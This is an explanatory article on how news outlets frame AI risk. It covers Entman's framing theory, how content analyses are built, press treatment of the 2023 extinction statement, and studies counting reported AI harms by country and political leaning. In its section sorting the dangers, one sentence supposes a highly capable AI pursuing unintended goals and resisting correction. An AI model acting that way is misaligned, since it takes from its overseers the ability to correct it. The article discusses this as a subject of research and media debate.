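# How news media frame AI risk, and the dispute between those who call the danger overstated and those who warn of catastrophe

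## What is a news frame, and what is there to frame in AI risk?

The AI dangers that news media cover range from biased hiring software to human extinction. Researchers, company executives and campaigners disagree about which dangers deserve attention, and in particular about whether warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Journalists have to decide which danger to report, whom to quote and what to put in the headline. Communication scholars study these decisions as framing.

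The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition of framing in *Framing* (1993). A writer frames an event by selecting some parts of it and making them more "salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A news frame can do up to four things: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

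A frame need not do all four jobs, and what it leaves out can matter as much as what it contains. Entman argued that American news before the Gulf War offered two remedies for Iraqi aggression: war now, or sanctions now and war probably later. He argued that because this frame left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, the option won few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

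A valence frame presents something mainly as a benefit or mainly as a harm. In the strictest case, the facts are identical and only the wording changes. Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters instead said that 400 people would die under that option, 22 percent chose it.

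News about technology rarely allows such a clean comparison. An article on AI that detects tumours and one on AI that clones voices for fraud differ in whether they make AI look good or bad, but they also report different facts, and both may be accurate. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, follows earlier theorists in calling this second kind of choice emphasis framing.

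Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues the public and politicians think important, whatever position the coverage takes. Its effect can differ from that of framing. For example, a columnist who dismisses an extinction warning as a publicity stunt frames the warning unfavourably but still draws readers' attention to extinction.

### How a content analysis works

Researchers measure how common a frame is through content analysis, in which they define a sample of articles, code each one by fixed rules and count the results. Graves-Sandriman, for example, studied generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) in the British press by searching Lexis+, a newspaper database, for articles up to the end of 2023 with "generative AI" or a close variant in the headline or opening. The search returned 320 articles, and removing duplicates left 240.

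To build a coding scheme, Graves-Sandriman closely read 20 of the articles, chosen at random, noted 55 themes, merged them into 18 groups and compiled lists of words that signal a theme. Software then searched all 240 articles for those words. Because a word count doesn't account for context, Graves-Sandriman checked the matches by hand and removed those where the writer negated or questioned the word, or where it was part of a company's name. Themes that appeared in a large enough share of articles counted as frames. Words for a "Revolutionary" frame, such as "breakthrough" and "transform", appeared in 63.8 percent of the articles.

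Different rules would have given different numbers. The sample excludes stories with no variant of "generative AI" in the headline or opening, even if they are about killer robots. It also excludes photographs, because the database holds only text. Separating themes from frames took judgement too. Words suggesting that AI is human-like appeared in 14.6 percent of the articles and counted as a frame, but words for ease of use, which appeared in 6.9 percent of a companion sample on big data, did not.

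Graves-Sandriman coded alone. Many studies use at least two coders, to check that a second person with the same instructions would assign the same labels. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them when a frame is rare, so researchers usually correct it for chance. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of articles on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rate. Suppose that two coders each find an extinction frame in 10 of 100 articles and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would yield 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. That is a poor result for 90 percent agreement, and deservedly so, since the coders have only five of their ten extinction articles in common.

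Coders can agree more often by reading more literally. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news about the mpox epidemic, two of the researchers wrote a codebook from a random 100 articles and then labelled 100 articles for seven frames. To improve reliability, they looked for explicit statements of a frame and avoided inferring one from connotation. This method misses insinuation, which much real framing relies on. The team then tested language models as coders, taking the first author's labels as the correct answers, so the test measured how well a model agreed with one particular reader. Researchers accept this limitation because the samples are now too large to code by hand. The dataset behind *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), for example, holds 12,924 news articles.

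Entman's more basic complaint about counting was that coders often count positive and negative remarks as though they all carried equal weight, when a word in a headline reaches far more readers than a word in the last paragraph. Readers also bring their own ideas to an article, so finding a frame there "does not guarantee" any influence on what they think. De Vreese, in *News framing*, divides the process into frame-building, which is how frames come about, and frame-setting, which is how they interact with what audiences already believe. Content analysis examines the text between the two, so researchers need experiments or surveys to study effects on readers.

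### Sorting the dangers

The phrase "AI risk" is vague and has become more so. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, journalists referred more often to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without saying which danger they meant.

Present harms are the damage AI is already doing or can do now, such as biased decisions, fraud, misinformation, job loss and surveillance. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to hurt people, for instance by designing a chemical weapon or attacking a computer network. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against human wishes and nobody can stop it. The most extreme outcome would be human extinction. Some researchers think a loss of control is possible because a system far more capable than people could pursue a goal its makers didn't intend and successfully resist correction.

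The categories overlap. Fraud with a cloned voice is both a present harm and misuse, and misuse of a sufficiently terrible weapon could also pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, divided the risks more finely in 2023, into eight categories. The Los Angeles Times, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), picked out four of the center's dangers: AI-designed chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, complete human dependence on machines, and synthetic minds beyond human control.

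### One sentence, three stories

On 30 May 2023 the same nonprofit published the 22-word Statement on AI Risk, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), for The New York Times. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among them. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed a longer open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models, but few of them came from the leading AI companies.

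The Statement supplies only half of a frame. It has a problem, extinction, and the word "should" carries a thin moral judgement, since it blames nobody. The cause is "AI", with no account of how AI would kill anyone. The remedy, "mitigating", could mean anything from a safety test to a worldwide ban. The organisers left these gaps deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, the nonprofit's director, told Roose that the text was short so that experts who disagreed about specific risks and solutions could all sign it, and that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". The organisers also had an agenda-setting aim. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post that announced the text online, they hoped to move existential risk from AI "further into the overton window", the range of views that people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

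Journalists added what the 22-word statement left out. The report that MPR News published as *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) opened with experts warning that AI could soon be "smarter and more powerful than us", which supplied a cause, and that it was time to impose limits, which supplied a remedy.

The organisers presented the Statement as a warning from scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn", although its list of notable signatories began with three chief executives. An Associated Press report, which the Utah news site KSL ran as *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, framed it in much the same way, though the photograph showed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In the report, David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who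 had helped to push for the Statement, said that people used to mock his concerns and that an AI system need not be self-aware to be a threat. Hendrycks compared the signatories with the nuclear scientists of the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb.

Other outlets focused on the executives. Bove's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (2023), in Fortune, featured Altman in the headline, the photograph and the second paragraph. Zahn's *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023), for ABC News, attributed the alarm to "business leaders and public figures", and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle ran the headline *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Roose listed the three chief executives ahead of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. This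 version of the story was newsworthy because it was odd for company leaders to warn against a technology they were racing one another to build.

Less than two and a half hours after Bove's report, Fortune published a newsletter in which Meyer, in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023), argued that the wording suited the executives because it exaggerated the power of their technology and committed them to nothing. The Los Angeles Times cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper added that social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then had a say when politicians wrote the laws. Wong made the fullest statement of the charge three days later in The Atlantic. *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (2023) combined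 an accusation of public relations, since a product that might end humanity must be very powerful, with one of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

The reports by KSL, Roose and Wong are good specimens of the three versions. Set against Entman's four functions, they compare as follows.

| Function | Scientists' warning | Famous executives | Suspected public relations or regulatory capture |
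|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI could wipe out humanity | Company leaders think their own products might one day threaten humanity | Talk of extinction draws lawmakers away from discrimination, scams and other existing harms |
| Cause | Fast progress towards systems that could get out of control | Rapidly improving technology and a race between companies | The companies' interest in looking powerful and shaping their own regulation |
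| Moral judgement | Early warning is responsible; ignoring it would repeat the failure over climate change | Divided: the executives are candid, and they carry on building | The warning is self-serving, even if some signatories are sincere |
| Remedy | None in the Statement; perhaps an international regulator | Government licences, an international safety body, cooperation between companies | Enforcement of existing law, disclosure of training data, corporate liability, antitrust legislation |

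The remedies differ most. In the executives' version, they come largely from OpenAI, because the Statement proposed none and Roose used what Altman and his colleagues had proposed elsewhere. Wong's remedies come from the companies' critics and would bind the companies immediately.

The three articles illustrate Entman's objection to simple tallies because they contain some of the same material. KSL's report includes the complaint that the warnings hype the product, Roose gives the sceptics a paragraph, and Wong quotes Bengio and Hendrycks in their own defence. A coder who ticked every theme present would score the articles much alike, while one who went by headline and opening would put each in a different category.

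Wong's version also depends on a claim about motives, which is harder to check than a list of signatures. Altman gave this claim some support when he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if the European Union's rules were too strict, only days after he had asked the US Senate for regulation. But Wong acknowledges that Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed. A commercial motive also does little to explain why people with no AI product to sell signed, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben, or why Hinton did, since he had just left Google to speak freely. Even hostile commentators disagreed about motives. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quoted an engineer who called the Statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". It also quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who said "They mean well. Most of them",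 although he considered the Statement a bluff.

The executives' version has lasted. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Statement's words in September 2023. It says the words came from an open letter published by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. That description leaves out the scientists and the nonprofit that actually published the text.

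People who argue over such stories fall roughly into two camps. One issues catastrophe warnings, which are public claims that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or permanently escape human control. The other camp, the overstatement critics, holds that such warnings exaggerate. Each camp makes several arguments. Some critics think the technology is too immature to threaten anyone's existence, some object that the warnings advertise the product, and others say the warnings distract from present harms. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. For example, someone can consistently believe that AI might cause extinction and that a chief executive who mentions it is advertising.

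Those who warn of catastrophe also differ among themselves. Krueger saw many ways for things to go wrong and was not committed to any one danger, Bengio feared catastrophe both from rogue AI and from people using it, and Hendrycks blamed an arms race between corporations. Not all of them accept that the public must choose between present and future dangers. Romo (2023), reporting for NPR, quoted Hendrycks answering the charge of distraction with "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'" and listing bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks.

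## Which AI risks do newspapers report, and does it depend on country and politics?

Between 2022 and 2024, English-language news about AI's dangers covered economic harm and deception far more than extinction. The best evidence comes from two large studies in which the same team counted the risks that news outlets reported. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Its companion study covered 27 countries and counted existential risk as a separate category.

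### Counting harms in 31,252 articles

For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 40 keywords. They took 31 of the keywords from common phrases in New York Times articles about AI, and the other nine from reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The search returned 921,057 links. To exclude press-release services and aggregators, they kept only the 178,172 links to sites on an existing list of news outlets. Their software retrieved 31,252 of those articles, or 17.5 percent, because the others were no longer online or were behind a paywall or registration page.

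GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, checked whether each article described at least one effect of an AI system on people, organisations or society, and identified 20,935 that did. It then wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect it found, producing 36,793 summaries from 12,385 of these articles. Finally, it assigned each summary to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk.

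The researchers compared the model's answers with their own on 300 random articles for the yes-or-no step and 300 random summaries for the last one. They scored it by F1, a measure that combines precision (P), the share of items the model put in a category that really belong there, with recall (R), the share of items belonging there that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4o's F1 scores, averaged across categories, were 0.82 on the filter and 0.90 on the classification, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines recall and precision, so a model that called every harm "misuse" would score low because its precision would be poor, even though it would find all the misuse. The researchers compared 50 articles with their summaries and judged the summaries sound for 48. For the other two articles, the model missed the harm in one and included a harm with no direct link to an AI system in the other.

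The scores are good, but the categories are very broad. The social and economic category includes unemployment, concentration of power, races between companies, weak regulation and carbon emissions. The safety failures category covers both AI systems that pursue their own goals against humanity's and systems that are merely unreliable, so a story about extinction and a story about a chatbot that gets arithmetic wrong can be classified the same way. Another team would also find it hard to repeat the classification exactly, because the prompt printed in the appendix lists the companion study's 32 labels instead of these categories.

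### Six countries

The table gives the percentage of each country's harm-reporting articles that mention each kind of risk. One article can mention several, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
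| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| Safety failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| *Number of articles* | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

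Malicious use includes fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons and deliberate disinformation, so a faked recording of a candidate counts here. The misinformation row covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread without anyone intending it. Malicious use is the largest category in India, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom, though its lead in the United Kingdom is barely a point, while social and economic harm is the largest in the United States and South Africa.

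Allaham and colleagues found statistically significant differences between countries in every category except privacy. But their test treats each article as an independent draw from a country's press, and one or two outlets dominate the smaller samples. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71 percent of the Israeli articles and Daily Maverick 72 percent of the South African ones; the Times of India and the broadcaster NDTV together supplied 76 percent of the Indian ones. With only 206 South African articles, chance could move the figure of 44.7 percent by about seven points in either direction. The researchers, who disclaim expertise on South Africa, suggest that its post-apartheid politics may explain its many stories about discrimination, but the interests of one newsroom would explain them equally well.

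The comparison between the United States and the United Kingdom uses much larger samples. Malicious use received a share of coverage seven percentage points higher in British outlets, and the two countries differed by less than two points on everything else. One newspaper also strongly affects this comparison, since The Guardian supplied 38 percent of the British articles.

Allaham and colleagues also compared the news articles with the academic papers behind the MIT repository. Malicious use appears in 71 percent of the papers and a third of the articles. This gap is weak evidence that journalists neglect the risk, because a paper that classifies AI risks tries to list them all, while a news story usually covers one or two. The ranking of the categories is more informative. Misinformation ranked seventh in the papers and fifth in the news, and the team concludes that journalists give more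 weight than researchers do to tangible effects on society.

### How often extinction comes up

None of the seven categories covers extinction alone, so the companion study is more useful on that risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used much the same search over the same period and retrieved 42,853 articles from 27 countries. GPT-4o found negative effects in 16,312 of them. Many of the articles must also appear in the six-country study, so the two counts are not independent.

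This time the team built its own categories. Two researchers independently labelled 1,060 summaries, starting from a classification based on government and company policies and adding categories, including existential risk, for harms that didn't fit. GPT-4o then reproduced their labelling less well than in the other study, with an average F1 of 0.60. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70 percent of the relevant summaries.

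Concentration of power was one of the risks the study dropped, because the model identified only 27 percent of the summaries about it. The study therefore can't show how often journalists cover this risk, which is close to the one that Lazar, Howard and Narayanan consider the greatest.

GPT-4o found 95 percent of the 38 summaries that the researchers had classified as existential risk, even though the printed prompt defines "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying error. A quarter of the summaries it labelled existential belonged in other categories, so its count may be somewhat high.

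| Risk | Share of 16,312 harm-reporting articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (mainly economic harm, deception and political misuse) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (mainly privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (mental health, overreliance, loss of human creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as hate speech, sexual images and incitement) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

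Existential risk appeared in about one in 14 of the articles that reported harms. The share was 9.0 percent in Europe, 6.7 percent in North America and lowest in Africa. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8 percent of all 42,853 articles, but that figure is a little unfair because the keywords included "virtual reality" and "speech recognition", which brought in many articles that would not be expected to mention extinction.

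Allaham and colleagues call existential risk a small but "not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage, and they see little sign that the press has given in to doomsday rhetoric. They seem right about the volume of coverage in those years. Economic risks alone, one part of the societal category, appeared in 25.3 percent of the articles, more than three times the share that mentioned existential risk. Surprisingly, environmental risks appeared in only about a quarter as many articles as existential risk, although AI's demand for electricity and water is already causing harm.

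The count doesn't measure prominence, though, and is open to Entman's criticism of tallies that ignore where in an article a remark appears. An average over 34 months also hides bursts of attention, such as the one that followed the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. The model summarised harms without recording who asserted them or whether the writer agreed, so a column that ridiculed the idea of extinction could add to the total.

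### Left and right

To compare American outlets by political leaning, Allaham and colleagues relied on a single website, Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets on a scale from left to right. It rates Mashable, Slate and Vox as left; The New York Times, The Washington Post and Wired as left-center; and Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business as right-center. Only 5.8 percent of the American articles came from outlets rated as right, and about three quarters of those came from HotAir, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller.

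Among articles that reported harm, 43.1 percent of those from the right group mentioned malicious use, compared with 36.2 percent of those from the left. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7 percent of these articles on the right and 36.7 percent on the left. The right-center group mentioned social and economic harm most often, at 40.2 percent, so the pattern isn't a steady trend from left to right. This may be because the right-center group contains so much of the business press. The widest gap in the data is between the right-center and right groups.

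Discrimination appeared in 36.1 percent of articles on the right and 24.9 percent on the left. The quotations explain the difference. Writers on the right complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour, that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives and that moderation systems flagged negative comments about women more readily than the same comments about men. Writers on the left described mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a facial recognition match that led to the wrongful arrest of a woman eight months pregnant.

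The two sides differed in a similar way on malicious use. On the right, the malicious actor was often a government that wanted to "make AI woke" or suppress conservative opinion. One complaint was that AI models favoured The Washington Post, NPR and PBS as news sources. On the left, the malicious actor was someone using AI to promote extremist content or baseless claims of voter fraud. Very few articles on the left suggested that AI could advise terrorists on biological weapons. The large share of complaints about liberal bias on the right may partly reflect the choice of sites, since the sample included NewsBusters, which exists to criticise what it regards as such bias in the media.

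The political difference most relevant to catastrophe warnings is in how articles covered safety failures. Left-leaning articles tended to describe weak and unreliable systems, for example that ChatGPT "relies on crude guardrails that can be easily broken". Right-leaning articles focused more on dangerous capabilities, and mentioned AI annihilating humankind or humanity losing control over its civilisation. The totals don't show this difference, and Allaham and colleagues illustrate it with quotations but don't count it, so its size is unknown.

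The 27-country study does give a count, which shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of harm-reporting articles from right-biased outlets around the world and 6.8 percent from left-biased ones. Regional comparisons are fragile. Allaham and colleagues report existential risk in 23.1 percent of right-biased articles in Australia and New Zealand, the highest share anywhere, but that group was so tiny that 3 articles out of 13 would give the same figure.

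Rating a whole outlet also obscures disagreement within it. Fortune, rated right-center on this scale, published both Bove's report of the Statement on AI Risk and Meyer's attack on it.

The two Allaham studies can't show which side is more hostile to AI, because they compare only articles that already report some harm. *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes a South Korean study that addresses this question. Mikyung Chang of Korea University and two trained coders examined 584 articles from the seven months after ChatGPT's release. The conservative newspaper Chosun Ilbo mostly used a "development" frame, which stressed growth, productivity and better healthcare. The progressive Hankyoreh was more likely to use a "crisis" frame, with stories about privacy, job losses and fake news. These are valence frames, which classify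 coverage as positive or negative, and the study uses one newspaper to represent each side.

Dolan adds that a 2023 US study also found liberal-leaning outlets more negative about AI, mainly because they feared it would reinforce social biases. Allaham and colleagues describe mixed results from older British studies. Brennen found in 2018 that right-leaning outlets favoured economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones favoured ethics, but Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines in 2023.

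All this is compatible with the American numbers, because a conservative press could publish fewer alarming articles about AI overall and still mention extinction more often in those it does publish. However, the pattern may already be out of date. In September 2026, NewsBusters, the second-largest source in the study's right group, published *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), which accused television networks of echoing "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse" to help the industry capture its regulators.

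### Who is responsible, and what changed in 2026

In Entman's terms, a list of risks covers only the problem. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, also studied cause and remedy. They recorded whom The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal held responsible for creating ethical concerns about generative AI and for solving them. The study partly fills a gap, because both newspapers have paywalls and the Journal is not on the list of outlets that supplied most of the six-country sample. The two newspapers discussed societal and economic impacts most often, as expected from the larger studies. They attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals. In this kind of research, attributing responsibility to society typically means blaming or calling on institutions, such as governments and industries, rather than particular people. Readers of these newspapers would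 therefore more often see AI's ethical problems presented as matters for collective action than as the fault of a reckless user or executive.

In a count from the first half of 2026, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets for CARMA, a media-monitoring company. The articles most often presented governments and regulators as responsible for AI's future. The 6,300 people in an accompanying survey put more of the responsibility on AI developers and the businesses that use their products.

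Sanchis also divided the objections to AI in this coverage by type. "Ethical concerns" made up 32 percent, but the category is hard to interpret because nearly any objection to AI is ethical. Job losses followed at 13 percent, monopoly power at 9 percent, and military use and privacy at 8 percent each. Bias, a common topic in earlier coverage, came last at 3 percent. The chart has no entry for extinction. CARMA tracked "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control" among 16 recurring narratives, but neither was among the four that Sanchis lists as the most prominent: AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race.

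According to Sanchis, the loss of human oversight was the dominant risk in 2025, and attention then moved to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. European outlets portrayed the risks as more severe than outlets elsewhere did, which is consistent with Europe's high share of existential coverage in the 27-country study. Some of the change over time could come from the sample, because CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes its analysis of 2025 as covering 12,000 articles in 37 markets, eight fewer markets than in 2026. CARMA's clients are communications departments, and its categories suit a company that wants to know which complaints it may face. This could be one reason extinction has no category of its own.

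The CARMA figures end in June 2026, so they don't cover the argument over human extinction that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described ten weeks later. The academic samples ended almost two years before that argument.

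## Is the coverage hype, alarm or caution, and who sets its tone?

Before ChatGPT, newspapers in the United States and Europe mostly treated AI as a useful technology with practical flaws. After ChatGPT's release, popular news sites wrote far more about AI's dangers. Grand promises about AI were rare in the leading American papers, despite a common complaint that journalists just repeat them. Journalists do rely heavily on people who build or sell AI, and articles that quote nobody else are usually favourable. Researchers have not yet shown that the quotations cause the favourable tone.

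Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that many computer scientists resent what they see as relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots". Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, thinks research mostly supports the opposite view, that coverage follows the industry's lead and often takes its claims at face value. Most of the 30 studies in a review Nielsen cites found that news media judged AI favourably and treated it as an economic story, though much of that research predates ChatGPT.

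### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined British coverage from about four years before ChatGPT appeared. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed American articles from July 2021 to June 2022, so despite its publication date it provides a pre-ChatGPT baseline.

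The choice of outlets matters too. Vicsek and colleagues picked three prestigious dailies. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, uses none of them. It excludes every site that requires a subscription and draws on popular free ones, including Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India.

Some researchers analyse only headlines. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, studied 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and describe them as "oscillating" between promise and danger. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, also chose headlines, arguing that readers expect them to express the most important point. Karanouh scored the sentiment of the wording and, according to Vicsek and colleagues, concluded that positive coverage still dominated. Neither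 method can detect when the body of an article qualifies or contradicts its headline.

"Hype" also has several definitions. Vicsek and colleagues require both extravagantly positive language and a rise in media attention. Their coders found such language in only a few articles, whereas Graves-Sandriman used a word list and counted "Revolutionary" among the frames in British news about generative AI. The two studies used different tests as well as different samples. For example, a sentence about software that will "transform" expense claims matches the word list, but a human coder would probably not call it grandiose.

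Different methods can produce opposite results even from the same newspapers. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, analysed eight newspapers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland twice, once with 11 trained coders and once with software that groups words into topics and estimates their sentiment. The largest category in both analyses covered AI as practical help or concrete danger. The human coders found mostly favourable positions in it, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues attribute the difference to the software's inability to account for context. For instance, an article about a program that detects cancer early reports good news but contains many negative words.

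The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of how newspapers on three continents wrote about AI's future. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) measures how often journalists describe language models as though they had minds.

| Study | Period of coverage | Material | Main result |
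|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen | Eight months, published in 2018 | Six British outlets | Nearly 60% of articles focused on industry products and announcements |
| Zai and colleagues | November 2020 to November 2022 | Eight newspapers in four countries | Mostly favourable according to human coders, less so according to software |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | 208 articles from three US dailies | 46% stressed benefits and 37% costs; little hype |
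| Ryazanov and colleagues | Six months either side of ChatGPT's launch | 5,846 articles from popular free sites | More language of danger after the launch |
| Roe and Perkins | January to May 2023 | 671 British headlines | Swings between promise and danger |
| Magalhães and Smit | June 2020 to September 2023 | One newspaper each in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil | AI is inevitable but its course is uncertain |
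| Nguyen and Wischnewski | 2022 to 2024 | 18,032 articles from 15 outlets | 8.8% of articles about language models gave them mental abilities |

The studies' results, arranged by date, suggest that coverage went from favourable to more alarmed, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after, so theirs is the best evidence that the coverage itself changed.

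### The year before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues searched a newspaper database for articles with AI among their main subjects and kept those that discussed it in the title or first paragraph. This left 100 articles from The Wall Street Journal, 60 from The New York Times and 48 from The Washington Post. Three graduate students coded them for 40 features. Their agreement, corrected for chance, generally exceeded 0.80.

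Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37 percent. Neither dominated in the rest. A minority of articles were one-sided, with 18 percent mentioning only benefits and 15 percent only costs.

Articles stressing benefits outnumber those stressing costs almost entirely because of one newspaper, the Journal. It supplied nearly half of the sample, and 58 percent of its articles stressed benefits while 27 percent stressed costs. The Times stressed costs slightly more often than benefits, 43 percent to 38, and the Post did so by a wider margin, 50 percent to 29. If each newspaper had equal weight, about 42 percent of articles would stress benefits and 40 percent would stress costs.

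Vicsek and colleagues found that most articles contained neither hype nor "disappointment rhetoric", their term for statements that AI has fallen short of earlier expectations. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two, and these sentences were connected to people in the industry who were developing the product. Disappointment was more common and sometimes filled a whole article. The Times, for example, presented IBM's Watson, once a celebrated AI system, as a lesson in hubris. The Journal didn't promote hype more than the others, and several of its articles attacked hype. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's technical limitations.

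The number of AI articles in the three newspapers also fell after peaking in 2019, then soared in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that AI was not in a hype phase in 2021–22. They call the mood "disillusionment", in which expectations are modest but still more positive than negative. This conclusion depends partly on the comparison years, because coverage was still far greater than in the early 2010s.

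Vicsek and colleagues' definition of hype excludes frightening exaggeration. A forecast that AI will soon be able to kill everyone also makes grand claims about AI's power, and some scholars call this "doomsday hype". Leaving it out made little difference to the results for 2021–22, when only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence and just five raised fears of massive job losses. One exception was a Washington Post column about whether a Google chatbot was alive, which raised the fear that humans had "spawned something we cannot govern". The researchers think coverage after ChatGPT probably amplified such fears, so a study of more recent articles would need a broader definition.

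The newspapers were more hopeful about AI's future than about its present. Nine in ten articles focused on the present, and among those that covered only the present, more emphasized AI's drawbacks (48 percent) than its benefits (39 percent). But 41 percent of all articles compared the present with the future, and the vast majority of these predicted that AI would improve in at least some respects.

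### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels sentences by the kinds of situation they describe, such as someone issuing a warning or something being at risk. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of AI articles in their sample rose from an average of 132 a month to 842. The share of labels related to danger rose by about a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, and the share for warnings tripled.

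The share of articles with at least one danger label also rose, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. This figure is less reliable, because the average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it. An article that mentions AI more often has more chances to mention a danger.

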